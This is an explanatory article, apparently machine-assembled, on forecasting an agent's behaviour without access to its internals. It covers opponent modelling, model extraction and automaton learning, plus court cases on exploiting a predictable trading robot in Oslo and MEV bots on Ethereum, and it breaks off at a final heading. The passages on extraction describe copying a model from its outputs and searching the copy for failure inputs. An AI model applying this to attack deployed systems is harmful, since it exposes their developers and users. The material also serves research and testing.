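# Predicting AI Agents from Their Behaviour When Their Internals Are Withheld

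## Predicting an agent without seeing inside it

Predicting an AI agent from its behaviour means using a record of its past actions to forecast what it will do next, without seeing its internals. The problem is older than modern AI. In the 1950s, game theorists studied players who forecast one another's moves from past play, and people building programs for chess, poker, negotiation and robot football later worked on the same problem, calling it opponent modelling. It now matters commercially because companies sell access to agents whose workings they keep secret.

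The target is the agent whose behaviour someone is trying to predict, and the observer is the outside party who makes the prediction, such as a rival, a customer or a safety tester. The target's internals are its weights (the numbers that training sets in a neural network), its source code, any hidden instructions, and any private reasoning it does before acting. When the developer withholds all of these but the observer can still see what the target does, the observer has black-box access.

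### Internals and policy

The answer turns on the difference between an agent's internals and its policy. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that maps what an agent has seen to what it does. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of the field, write it as P(a | H), the probability of action a after history H. Different internals can produce the same policy. Take two programs for repeated rock-paper-scissors, and number rock 0, paper 1 and scissors 2:

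- Program A: after rock play paper, after paper play scissors, after scissors play rock.
- Program B: play (opponent's last move + 1) mod 3.

If two programs both play whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move, an observer cannot tell them apart from any series of games. An observer who has worked out the rule can still predict either program without knowing which one is running.

Neural networks have the same property on a larger scale. Many are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. Multiplying everything that goes into such a unit by a positive number c, and dividing everything that comes out by c, leaves all the network's answers unchanged. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, conclude that inputs and outputs can at best identify the class of networks that behave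 alike, never the particular weights. Any network in that class would serve equally well for prediction.

Having an agent's internals does not by itself make its behaviour easy to predict. Jagielski and colleagues show that, even with all the weights in view, deciding whether two networks always give the same outputs is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But someone who holds the weights can run the network on any input, as many times as they like, without the developer noticing. This ability is a large part of what an observer loses when the weights are withheld, and how much the loss matters depends on how many runs the observer can get by other means.

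The definition of a policy also covers agents that learn. A target that acts differently on Friday because of what happened on Monday still follows a single rule that maps histories to actions, although that rule is much harder to reconstruct.

### What the observer can see

The weakest form of access is passive observation, which means watching the target act in situations the observer did not choose, for example by studying an archive of old matches. The archive covers only situations that happened to arise. If a program plays recklessly after three straight losses but has never lost three in a row, the archive will not show this. *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains* (Nashed and Zilberstein, 2022) separates such data, which most systems rely on, from data the modeller gathers by intervening in the game.

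An observer who plays against the target can probe it with moves chosen to reveal how it responds. Each probe has to be a legal move in a game that counts, reaching the situation of interest may take many moves, and the probe can change what it was meant to measure. Albrecht and Stone list safe exploration among the field's open problems for that last reason. For example, betraying a partner that never forgives, even once as a test, will end cooperation for the rest of the game.

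Being able to choose inputs freely removes most of these difficulties. A customer of a paid prediction service can submit any inputs in any order, repeat them, and often start fresh each time, so that earlier questions don't affect later answers.

An observer learns more from each query when the output includes probabilities. If a classifier (a network that sorts inputs into labelled classes) returns only the label "cat", the observer can't tell whether the network gave that label 51% or 99%. Jagielski and colleagues rank five levels of access to a classifier's output: the top label alone, that label with its confidence score, the scores of the top few labels, the scores of all labels, and the logits, which are the raw numbers from which the network computes the scores.

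The strongest form of black-box access is having enough of a model's outputs to train a copy. Rebuilding all or part of a model from its answers to queries is called model extraction, and training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The copy gives the observer something close to what the developer tried to withhold. The observer can run it in private and search for inputs on which it fails, in the hope that the original fails on them too. The number of outputs can matter more than control over the inputs, so a large enough archive of answers to other people's questions might be enough.

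### Fidelity, forecasts and payoff

How good is the resulting prediction? There are at least three ways to score it, and they can disagree badly.

Fidelity is the probability that a copy gives the same output as the target, mistakes included, on an input drawn from a chosen distribution. It differs from accuracy, which is how often the copy is right. If the target misreads a smudged 7 as a 1, a faithful copy must misread it too. Fidelity can depend heavily on the distribution. In an experiment by Jagielski and colleagues on small pictures of clothing, trained copies agreed with the original on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures but only 60.2% of uniformly random inputs.

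Forecasting loss scores stated probabilities. Suppose that the target takes some action with true probability q and the observer forecasts f. The Brier score is (f − a)², where a is 1 if the target takes the action and 0 if it does not. Its average works out as

(f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The observer can reduce (f − q)² to zero by forecasting f = q. The remaining term, q(1 − q), comes from the target's randomness, and no observer can remove it.

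Fidelity, the rate at which a model's choices match the target's, and forecasting loss can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose the target chooses "left" with probability 0.7 and "right" otherwise. A model that always chooses left matches the target 70% of the time, while a perfect copy that draws its own random numbers matches it only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). But the perfect copy's forecast of 0.7 for left has an average Brier score of 0.21, which is better (lower) than the 0.30 for the other model's forecast of 1.

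Predictions can also be judged by payoff. Exploitation means earning more against a target than its best-defended policy would have allowed. Even a perfect forecast does not always make this possible. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player that picks each move with probability one third is following a mixed strategy, a policy that chooses among actions with fixed probabilities. An opponent who knows this policy exactly still gains no advantage from it. Nashed and Zilberstein argue that payoff is nonetheless the proper test when the purpose is exploitation, because researchers model opponents in the expectation that better estimates will yield better strategies. They add that many studies never check whether this happens.

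Experiments with language models suggest that the check is worth making. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had open-weight models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that always played the same move. A win was worth 1 point and a loss −1. They measured regret, the gap between the reward for the best possible response and the reward the player earned. When asked to predict the program's next move, models from the Llama-2 and Falcon families were right 92% to 97% of the time. When the same models played, their regret was 0.86 to 1.02 points a round, about the same as for random play. If they had acted on their own predictions, it would have been between 0.05 and 0.12.

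The rock-paper-scissors result came from early models, and *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a similar failure in GPT-4, which kept choosing its own preferred option against a partner that alternated between two. Newer systems show the gap as well, at least on harder tasks. The benchmark *EnactToM* (2026) pairs questions about other agents' beliefs with tasks that require acting on those beliefs. On its hard tasks, Gemini-Pro averaged 63.3% on the belief questions but completed 6.7% of the tasks in single runs. None of the seven frontier models tested completed any of the hard tasks reliably. These are coordination tasks, so they provide only indirect evidence about exploitation.

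Payoff can also rise without good forecasts. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) trained the small language model Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves in a repeated hide-and-seek game with two hiding places. The model played against programs with known rules, so the researchers could compare each forecast with the opponent's true probability. Before training, the model lost about 14 points per 50-round match against one adaptive opponent in either role. Afterwards it gained 2.3 points a match as seeker and lost only 1.2 as hider. A second version, trained to write out its reasoning, also played better in both roles, but its forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for a constant guess of one half. The forecasting test used only six short histories, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap is wide.

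Xie and colleagues also gave a much larger model, GPT-5.4, the opponent's actual beliefs about what the model would do next. GPT-5.4 then chose the best available action 96.3% of the time, up from 66.7%. The hard part of that test was inferring the opponent's state from the opponent's moves, whereas the models in the rock-paper-scissors games had the forecast but did not use it.

### Families of opponent model

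An opponent model is the observer's predictive model of the target's policy. Albrecht and Stone's survey divides the field into seven families of method, and Nashed and Zilberstein's divides it into three approaches to learning, but four ideas recur.

One approach is to reconstruct the policy directly from observed actions. The classic example is fictitious play, which dates from 1951 and uses the frequencies of the target's past moves as the forecast. If the target has played rock 60 times in 100, the forecast gives rock a probability of 0.6. A better version keeps a separate tally for each circumstance, such as the move after a loss. However, Albrecht and Stone point out that conditioning on the last n observations, each with m possible values, can require mⁿ tallies, and the observer seldom knows in advance which circumstances matter.

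Where data are scarce, the observer can instead assume that the target is one of several known types, each a complete policy. The observer gives each type a starting weight, called a prior, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as behaviour comes in. Suppose the types are "always rock" and "uniformly random", with equal weight. Three rocks in a row have probability 1 under the first and 1/27 under the second, so the weight on "always rock" rises to 27/28, or 96%. The method can fail when the true type is not on the list. A target that plays rock for fifty rounds and then switches to paper for good would look like "always rock" until the switch and fit neither type afterwards. Albrecht and Stone warn that the weights only compare the candidates, so the observer cannot tell from them that all the candidates are wrong. They suggest adding a statistical test that can reject a model outright,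 after which the observer falls back on a safe default. A list without the true type may still be useful. In one pursuit game they describe, the method worked well as long as the list included a similar type.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines reconstruction with Bayesian weighting. Its system, ROTE, prompts a language model to write many short Python programs that might explain a sequence of moves, then weights them by how well they fit. Each correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 1 − ε, and each miss multiplies it by ε divided by the number of other actions. With six possible actions, as in the paper's grid world, and ε set at 0.1 for illustration, the factor for a correct prediction is 45 times the factor for a miss. After watching 20 steps by a person carrying out a simple routine, ROTE predicted the next moves about as well as human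 onlookers did overall, though the onlookers were much better at some routines, including a clockwise patrol.

Goal inference means working out where the target is heading. If a walker has passed the turning for the station, the station is probably not the destination. Albrecht and Stone describe methods that formalise this by keeping only goals whose best plan contains the steps seen so far. These methods often predict the destination better than the next step. They also tend to assume that the target acts efficiently and does not know that anyone is watching.

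In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) trained a network to turn partial observations of a rival forager into a map of its likely destinations, then gave the map to a game-playing agent. The agent kept its advantage over a version without the map when it faced a new kind of forager, but lost it against an opponent whose goal was to track the agent. The advantage was smaller where food was plentiful. In that setting, some of it remained even when they blanked out the predictions after training, so part of the gain came from steadier training rather than foresight during the game.

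The last idea is to reason about the target's reasoning. If the target expects the observer to play rock again, it will play paper, so the observer should play scissors. The target may run the same calculation one level deeper, and this could continue without end, so these methods stop at a fixed depth. A few levels may be enough. Albrecht and Stone cite a model fitted to a large body of human play, in which people's average depth was 1.5, and tests between artificial agents in which going deeper than two levels brought no significant benefit. The approach takes a lot of computation and assumes that the target responds sensibly to its beliefs.

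### Two elementary counts

How many interactions does all this take? Two simple calculations give a sense of scale.

Suppose the observer has a list of N deterministic policies that includes the true one, and can always find a probe with two possible answers that splits the remaining candidates in half. After k answers, N/2ᵏ candidates remain, so log₂ N answers are enough to identify the policy. Twenty answers pick one policy out of about a million. At most 2ᵇ programs fit in b bits, so b such answers would identify the behaviour of any one of them.

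Good probes are not always available. If the 1,024 candidates behave identically except that each responds to its own secret password, each probe can test only one candidate, and finding the right one takes 1,023 probes in the worst case. A passive observer cannot choose probes, and so cannot distinguish two policies that differ only in a situation that never arises. Finding a small program that fits the answers can also be computationally hard, even when the answers contain enough information to identify it.

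Randomness calls for a different count. Let the target take an action with unknown probability p in some situation, and let the observer see that situation n times, with independent choices each time. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, bounds the chance that the observed frequency misses p by ε or more at 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for n gives

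n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

To estimate p within 0.05 at 95% confidence, 738 observations are enough. Estimating it within 0.01 takes about 18,400, because five times the precision requires twenty-five times as many observations. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer: going from 95% to 99% at the 0.05 margin increases the number only from 738 to 1,060. The formula is conservative because it has to hold for every p. For a fair coin, a normal approximation gives about 385 instead of 738.

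These numbers are for one situation. If the target's choice depends on its last ten observations, each with two possible values, there are 1,024 situations. Seeing each one 738 times takes about 756,000 observations if they all occur equally often, and more if they don't. A structured opponent model can reduce the total by using patterns shared between situations, which is much of the reason for using one instead of separate tallies. If the target changes its policy during the count, the older observations become less useful.

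The value of the precision depends on the stakes. Suppose an observer scores 1 for guessing the target's choice correctly and −1 for guessing wrong. If the target favours one side with probability 0.55, an observer who has spotted the bias gains an average of 0.10 a round. At 0.51 the gain falls to 0.02, and by this formula the observer may need about 18,400 rounds to be confident which side the target favours. If the target's output included the probability, the observer would need only one query.

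## Trading robots in Oslo and on Ethereum

An observer may need to see only a few moves to work out a program's simple fixed rule, and a trading program makes its moves in public all day. In the winter of 2007–08, two Norwegian day traders who did not know each other worked out how a program on the Oslo stock exchange set its prices, and made money from it in the same way. Both traded through internet brokers and ended each day holding no shares. In *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett) decided whether this was a crime.

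### A robot that moved its prices after every trade

The target belonged to Timber Hill, a brokerage that specialised in automated trading. The robot acted as a market maker, offering all day to buy and sell the same share, asking slightly more than it bid and aiming to earn the difference. The shares in the case (Hafslund B, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell B) attracted little other trading.

Each of the two traders noticed, by watching orders and trades, that the robot moved both of its prices after every trade, however few shares changed hands and even when part of its offer remained unsold. They guessed from this regularity that they were dealing with a pre-programmed computer. They needed only the rule they had inferred and never saw the robot's code.

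The rule was weak because it ignored volume. A purchase of 1,000 shares is much better evidence of demand than a purchase of 10, but the robot raised its prices after either. A trader could therefore move the price with small, cheap trades and make large ones once the price was favourable.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that the robot bids 99 kroner for up to 1,000 shares, offers 1,000 shares at 101, and moves both prices by one krone after each trade. The traders' method had three phases:

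1. The trader buys all 1,000 shares at 101. The robot raises its prices to 100 and 102. The trade confirmation names Timber Hill, so the trader now knows that the robot is on the other side.
2. The trader buys 10 shares at 102, far fewer than the robot is offering. The robot withdraws the rest and moves to 101 and 103. Four more purchases of 10 shares, at 103, 104, 105 and 106, bring its prices to 105 and 107.
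3. The trader sells 1,000 shares back to the robot at 105. The robot lowers its bid to 104, and the trader sells the last 50 shares at that price.

The trader has spent 106,200 kroner and received 110,200, a gain of 4,000 before brokerage fees. The whole gain comes from the first 1,000 shares, because the trader bought the other 50 only to move the price, and in this example they bring in what they cost. If the robot had moved its prices in proportion to volume, at one krone per 1,000 shares, the five small purchases together would have raised its bid by only 0.05 kroner, and the trader would have lost money. The two traders also used the method in reverse, selling a large block, pushing the price down with small sales and then buying the shares back more cheaply.

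The scheme depended on the robot's programming and on the lack of other buyers and sellers, who would have disturbed the price. The traders usually had to finish the whole sequence within a few minutes, before anyone else broke the pattern.

Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 instances between November 2007 and March 2008, with a gross gain of 243,000 kroner, and the other with 30 instances between January and March 2008, with a gross gain of 156,442 kroner. The gains averaged about 5,800 and 5,200 kroner an instance, respectively. Brokerage fees reduced the profit, and the traders sometimes lost money.

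Such a rule takes little data to establish. If the robot had only a 50% chance of moving its prices after each small trade, the probability of it moving them after ten in a row would be 1 in 1,024. The traders also needed to predict only how the robot would respond to their next trade, not what the shares were worth or where its prices would be the next day. They could check this prediction after every small purchase before risking money on another, although by then they already held the large block.

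### Three votes to two

The exchange's surveillance system had flagged the trading repeatedly, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange halted trading in Odfjell B because of wide price swings. In 2010 Oslo District Court convicted both traders of market manipulation. It gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and ordered the confiscation of 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and the prosecution took the case to the Supreme Court.

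Justice Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, found that the trading did fit the statute's definition of manipulation. The two traders had created price swings rather than just betting on them, as most short-term traders do. Their purchases suggested a demand for the shares that did not exist, and the resulting prices were artificial. It made no difference that the trades were real or that the effect lasted only minutes. Webster cited an EU Court of Justice ruling on a trader who had held a price artificially low for one second.

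She nevertheless voted to acquit. Norwegian criminal law allows a court to exempt conduct that falls within the wording of a statute but that the legislature did not mean to punish. It counted against an exemption that the traders plainly intended to move the price and had no respectable purpose for doing so. In their favour, the court's experts and several market participants regarded the method as generally acceptable, and the traders had acted openly and given no false information. They were also small traders and usually took less than the full volume on offer, which avoided signalling to others that the share was underpriced.

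Two of Webster's reasons bear directly on prediction. One is that much ordinary trading consists of anticipating other participants and adapting to them, and the traders' method was similar. It had even made the market more efficient, because Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices after every trade. The other is that a firm may sensibly use a program that loses some money to counterparties who respond rationally to its pattern, because a better program could cost more than the losses. Webster was reluctant to let criminal law limit other investors' freedom to adapt to a pre-programmed pattern. She said she had reached her conclusion with doubt. Justices Endresen and Falkanger agreed with her.

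Justice Tønder dissented, and Justice Tjomsland joined him. Tønder saw no legitimate purpose in creating an artificial price solely to profit from it. If the traders had wanted to expose a flaw, they could have told the financial regulator and asked whether they could keep using it. He also did not accept that Timber Hill was the only party with reason to complain. The head of derivatives at DnB NOR Markets had contacted the exchange several times because swings in one of the shares affected the bank's products.

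Tønder also rejected the comparison between the robot and an incompetent human trader, because a person who traded like this would soon notice the losses and stop. The robot could not correct itself, so the losses continued until the people responsible for it noticed. Whatever the argument's legal weight, the traders' model of the robot stayed accurate for months because the robot did not learn from being exploited.

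### Baiting bots on Ethereum

The second case involved much more money and used prediction less directly. Ethereum is a public ledger, or blockchain, on which people trade cryptocurrencies. New transactions wait in a public queue until a participant called a validator adds a batch of them, known as a block, to the ledger. Automated traders called MEV bots scan the queue for orders they can profit from. MEV stands for "maximal extractable value", the most anyone can gain by choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order.

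The bots in this case made "sandwich" trades. When such a bot finds someone about to buy a token, it buys first, lets the other purchase push the price up, and sells immediately afterwards. According to *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024), which summarises the indictment to attack it, the bots sent their two trades and the other buyer's trade as a bundle to a block builder, which assembled a full block. An intermediary called a relay then offered the block to a validator.

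A second invented example shows why the order matters. Many trading pools hold two currencies and set the price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Suppose a pool that charges no fees holds 100 dollars and 100 tokens, a product of 10,000, and someone announces a purchase of tokens for 100 dollars.

- A bot buys first and pays 900 dollars. The pool now holds 1,000 dollars, so it must keep 10 tokens, and the bot receives 90.
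- The announced purchase goes through. The buyer pays 100 dollars and receives less than one token.
- The bot sells its 90 tokens back for about 999 dollars and makes a profit of 99, nearly all of what the buyer paid.

The bot has staked 900 dollars to earn 99, which is safe only if the trades happen in that order. Suppose the buyer already holds 90 tokens and, after the bot has paid, can replace the announced purchase with a sale of those tokens. The sale returns the pool to 100 dollars and 100 tokens, and the supposed buyer leaves with the bot's 900 dollars. The bot is left with 90 tokens that it can sell for only about 47 dollars.

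According to prosecutors, two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, did something similar on a very large scale in April 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* that they planned for months and "learned the trading behaviors" of their targets. CoinDesk (2024) reported from the indictment that the brothers set up 16 validators and targeted three traders who ran MEV bots. They first used bait transactions to find out how those bots traded. Each bait tested a bot in a live market and risked losing money to it. ForkLog reported that the validators alone required a stake of 529.5 ether, worth about $880,000.

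On the day of the attack, the brothers placed at least eight more baits. Blockworks' *DOJ charges 2 brothers tied to $25M attack on MEV bots* quotes the indictment, which alleged that they knew these would make the bots respond. The bots responded by paying about $25 million for the tokens, or some $3 million a bait. Ethereum selects validators at random to propose blocks, so the timing depended partly on chance. Protos' *US indicts Ethereum validators for exploiting MEV trader* says the brothers waited until one of their own validators was due for a turn before they set the bait.

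The bots relied heavily on being able to resell what they bought. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes an example that prosecutors presented at trial, in which a bot paid $2.3 million in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, for $8.25 worth of Shiba Inu tokens.

### What prediction contributed and what the flaw contributed

The brothers could not have taken the bots' money by prediction alone. Normally a validator commits to a block before seeing its contents and cannot then rearrange it. If that had held, the bots would have completed their sandwiches and the brothers would have lost money on every bait, like the buyer in the example who paid 100 dollars for less than one token.

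A flaw in the relay software changed this by releasing the block's contents to the brothers' validator without a proper commitment. The brothers let the bots' purchases stand and replaced their own baits with sales of tokens they already held. The bots' closing sales then failed, leaving the bots with practically worthless tokens.

The flaw also reduced how much the brothers had to predict, because once they could see inside the block, they could read the bots' orders directly. They needed only coarser forecasts of which baits the bots would take, in which tokens, and roughly how much money the bots would commit. From these, they knew which tokens to hold in advance. Without the forecasts, the brothers could have used the flaw only to see whatever trades happened to be in the block when their turn came. The scheme needed both the forecasts and the flaw, so the $25 million cannot be divided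 between them.

According to the indictment, the bots' bundles contained coded conditions to preserve the order of the trades. The first purchase would go ahead only if the bait followed immediately and the bot's own sale came right after it. The *Defendants' Memorandum* objects that, if so, the purchases should have been impossible once the baits were gone, and that the indictment never explains why they went ahead. The memorandum also disputes the claim that the tokens were hard to sell.

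Other cases suggest that baiting such bots can be profitable even without this flaw. The defence cited a 2021 CoinDesk article by William Foxley. According to its headline, a trader made a $250,000 profit by "poisoning" front-running miners. Miners added blocks to Ethereum before validators took over that job. The article appeared well over a year before Ethereum validators began using MEV-Boost, the software at issue in the Peraire-Bueno case. The trader's profit was about a hundredth of what the brothers took.

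### From mistrial to acquittal

US prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grads Charged in $25 Million Ethereum Heist Must Face Trial* (2025) reports that the brothers argued nobody could have known such conduct was criminal, but a judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2025. At the trial that autumn, prosecutors described a "bait and switch". The defence compared the scheme to stealing a base in baseball, according to Blockworks' *Reasoning by analogy*. The jury could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025.

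The two sides then argued over whether the evidence could support a conviction. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could influence its recipient. Prosecutors pointed to the switch from purchases to sales and to the invalid signature the brothers had sent to the relay. James Peraire-Bueno's lawyer replied that the baits contained no promise about the order of trades in the block, DL News reported.

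The advocacy group DeFi Education Fund (2025) supported the defence with a comparison to "spoofing", in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them. US courts have treated spoofing on commodity exchanges as fraud, but traders on those exchanges agree to rules that require genuine orders. The group argued that Ethereum has no terms of use, so traders make no such promise when they submit a transaction there.

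On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers of all charges, and there will be no retrial. She accepted that the message to the relay contained false data, but the relay never checked that data, so the falsehood "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient" and could not be material. She called Ethereum "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes her finding that the trades took place outside any regulated market with rules against such conduct. The money-laundering charge failed because it depended on the fraud charge.

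Toon's *Code is Law* (2026) notes that Clarke also compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg. In 2022 Eisenberg manipulated the price of the cryptocurrency MNGO so that Mango Markets, an automated lending platform, would lend to him against his inflated holdings. A court overturned his wire fraud conviction in 2025, partly because the platform had no rules against manipulation and did not formally require borrowers to repay. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) reports that the court found no false statement in the absence of such rules.

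The Oslo and New York acquittals rest on different grounds. The Norwegian statute covered misleading signals, and the traders were acquitted only because of an exemption that two of the five judges would have refused. A larger scheme, or one that misled other investors, might well have ended in conviction. The American charge required a lie that mattered to its recipient, so the size of the scheme made no difference. Clarke stressed that she was not deciding whether the brothers had acted morally or committed some other crime. Neither court treated learning a program's behaviour and acting on it as an offence in itself, though the decisions do not give a general right to exploit a predictable program.

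### What the repairs changed

Timber Hill repaired the robot so that it no longer moved its prices after every trade, which made the traders' model of it wrong. A trader who kept buying 10 shares at a time, expecting a higher bid, would have been left with unwanted shares and brokerage fees.

On Ethereum, the fix was made to MEV-Boost rather than to the trading bots. Flashbots, which makes MEV-Boost, issued an update soon after the exploit came to light, according to Axios' *DOJ busts two brothers for complex $25M Ethereum exploit* (2024). The update stopped the brothers from seeing and rearranging the block as they had before, but it did not change how the bots chose their trades. What the brothers knew about the bots could still be true, although using it in the same way would now cost them money. To make that knowledge obsolete, the bots' owners would have had to change the bots. Baiting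 also continued after the update. A later headline on the news site Protos, to which Toon links, reports that a bot called JaredFromSubway.eth lost $7.5 million to a "honeypot", or baited trap.

Ordinary users also protected themselves by hiding their orders from the bots. Axios reported that by 2024 most Ethereum traders were sending their orders through private channels. Bots can't see these orders, so they have fewer chances to sandwich trades, but their policy stays the same.

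The two cases also differ in how much time the targets' owners had to react. The charged trades in Oslo ran for more than four months and brought in about 400,000 kroner in total. Timber Hill could have noticed and stopped its losses at any point. Webster's argument that a firm might reasonably tolerate a predictable robot fits small, slow losses like these. The bots on Ethereum lost $25 million in about 12 seconds, too fast for anyone to step in.

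## Programs with few internal states, and programs with a secret key

The Oslo traders guessed their target's rule from its regularity and had no assurance that they had found all of it. Computer scientists have a procedure that gives this assurance if the target is a finite automaton, a program whose memory can be in only a fixed number of states. Each state determines the program's next move, and the other player's reply determines the next state.

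Researchers often study such programs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose at the same time each round whether to cooperate or defect. Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* gives each player 3 points a round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing.

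The best-known automaton for this game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It has two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Below, C and D are the target's moves, and c and d are the observer's.

### Learning tit-for-tat by experiment

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, reconstructs an unknown automaton from two kinds of question. In a membership query, the observer restarts the target, plays a chosen sequence of moves and sees what the target does next. In an equivalence query, the observer proposes a complete model, and a teacher who knows the target either confirms it or gives a counterexample, a sequence of moves on which the model and the target differ.

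Against tit-for-tat, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. The observer restarts the target and sees its opening move, C. The model has one state.
2. After a restart and c, the target plays C. This matches the opening state, so the model needs nothing new.
3. After a restart and d, the target plays D. No state in the model does this, so the observer adds one, reached by playing d.
4. The observer tries both moves from the new state. After d, c the target plays C, as in the opening state. After d, d it plays D, as in the new one.
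5. Every move from every state now leads to a known state. The observer proposes the two-state model, and the teacher confirms it.

That took five membership queries and one equivalence query. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, shows how the teacher helps. It plays C on its first move and after either c or d, so the observer's first model always cooperates. The teacher then gives the counterexample d, d, after which the target defects.

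The observer now looks for the point at which the model went wrong. According to the model, the first d leaves the target in its opening state, so playing a single d should have the same result as playing two. It does not. The first d must therefore have led to a state that the model lacks, and playing another d is the test that reveals it. With this test added, the observer records two things for each sequence:

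| Observer's moves so far | Target's next move | Target's next move if the observer first adds d | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | C | C | state 1 |
| d | C | D | state 2 |
| d, d | D | D | state 3 |
| c | C | C | state 1 |
| d, c | C | C | state 1 |
| d, d, c | C | C | state 1 |
| d, d, d | D | D | state 3 |

The three-state model is correct. Finding it took ten membership queries and two equivalence queries.

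The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes, proves a general limit. If the target has m states, the observer has k possible moves and the longest counterexample has n moves, L* needs at most m equivalence queries and

m²(1 + k) + m log₂ n

membership queries. The last term covers the search for the faulty step, which halves the counterexample each time. A target with 100 states, two possible moves for the observer and counterexamples of up to 100 moves would take at most about 30,700 membership queries.

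The teacher is unrealistic, since no rival will confirm that an observer's model of it is correct. Lecture notes from the University of Warsaw point out that membership queries alone can never identify the target automaton, because infinitely many automata agree with any finite set of answers. Even if the observer knows the maximum number of states, some of them may be very hard to reach. In practice, an observer can use the current model to predict the target's moves and treat each wrong prediction as a counterexample. This works only if play reaches the situations in which the model is wrong.

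Inferring how a program works is even harder if one can only observe it, without running experiments. *Inferring Automata and its Application to Compositional Verification* (Easwaran, 2005) cites proofs by Angluin and E. Mark Gold that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a given set of observations is NP-complete, and so computationally hard.

### Targets that cannot be restarted

L* restarts the target before each experiment. An observer can't restart a trading robot or an opponent in a long match, so each experiment has to begin in whatever state the last move left the target. Rivest and Schapire (1989), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, solved this by replacing the restart with a homing sequence, a series of moves after which the observer can tell the target's current state from its responses. That state may differ from one run to the next. Every finite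 automaton has a homing sequence.

Suppose a target ignores the observer and repeats C, C, D forever. An observer who joins in the middle can work out the target's place in the cycle from any two consecutive moves by the target. After C, C the next move is D. After C, D the cycle starts again, and after D, C there is one more C before the D. Any two moves by the observer therefore form a homing sequence for this target.

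The observer does not know a homing sequence at the start and has to build one. Fortnow and Whang describe a version of the method for matching pennies, a game in which the observer wins a round by choosing the same side of a coin as the target. The observer repeatedly plays a trial sequence and assumes that identical responses mean identical states. If the same continuation later wins after one such response and loses after another, the trial sequence has failed to distinguish two states, and the observer adds that continuation to it. Each extension separates at least one pair of states, so the observer needs at most n(n − 1)/2 extensions for a target with n states, each of up to n² + 3n moves. For five states, that is at most ten extensions of up to 40 moves each.

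An observer playing matching pennies against an automaton needs no teacher, because each loss is a counterexample to its current model of the automaton. It only has to find a cycle of moves that wins every round, not learn the whole automaton. Fortnow and Whang prove that the number of rounds this takes grows only polynomially with the number of states.

Rivest and Schapire's more general algorithm still uses a teacher. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* removes the need for both the teacher and the restart for automata in which a random walk quickly visits every state. The number of random moves this takes is the automaton's cover time. If random moves rarely reach some state, the cover time is long and the method loses its advantage.

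### From a model to a best reply

Once the observer has a model of the program, it can calculate the best reply. Play against a finite automaton can settle into a repeating cycle, and *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!* (Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein, 1996) notes that the observer needs to compare only cycles that visit no state twice. Against tit-for-tat, the best reply is constant cooperation, which earns 3 points a round, while alternating between defection and cooperation averages 2 and constant defection soon earns 1.

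Alternating between defection and cooperation averages 3.5 points a round against tit-for-two-tats, because the observer never defects twice in a row and so earns 4 and 3 in turn. Distinguishing this program from tit-for-tat is therefore worth half a point a round. An observer who mistakes tit-for-tat for tit-for-two-tats loses a full point a round until the mistake becomes clear.

Carmel and Markovitch (1996), in *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents*, combined the two steps in one agent, which inferred its opponent's automaton from the opponent's moves, without a teacher, and computed the best reply to it. In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997), they added exploration, moves chosen partly to improve the model. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, their agent did better than agents that never adapted and reinforcement-learning agents, which adjust their play in response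 to rewards. Exploration improved its results significantly.

An observer without a fixed procedure such as L* has more difficulty deciding what to try next. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, on working out six kinds of hidden rule, including opponents' game strategies. In the game tasks, a model could play the hidden opponent 10 or 20 times before the scored game. Across all six kinds of task, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored over 70% on most easy problems and about 40% on most hard ones. The models were commonly weak at planning experiments that would refine their hypotheses.

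### How many mistakes a Bayesian observer can make

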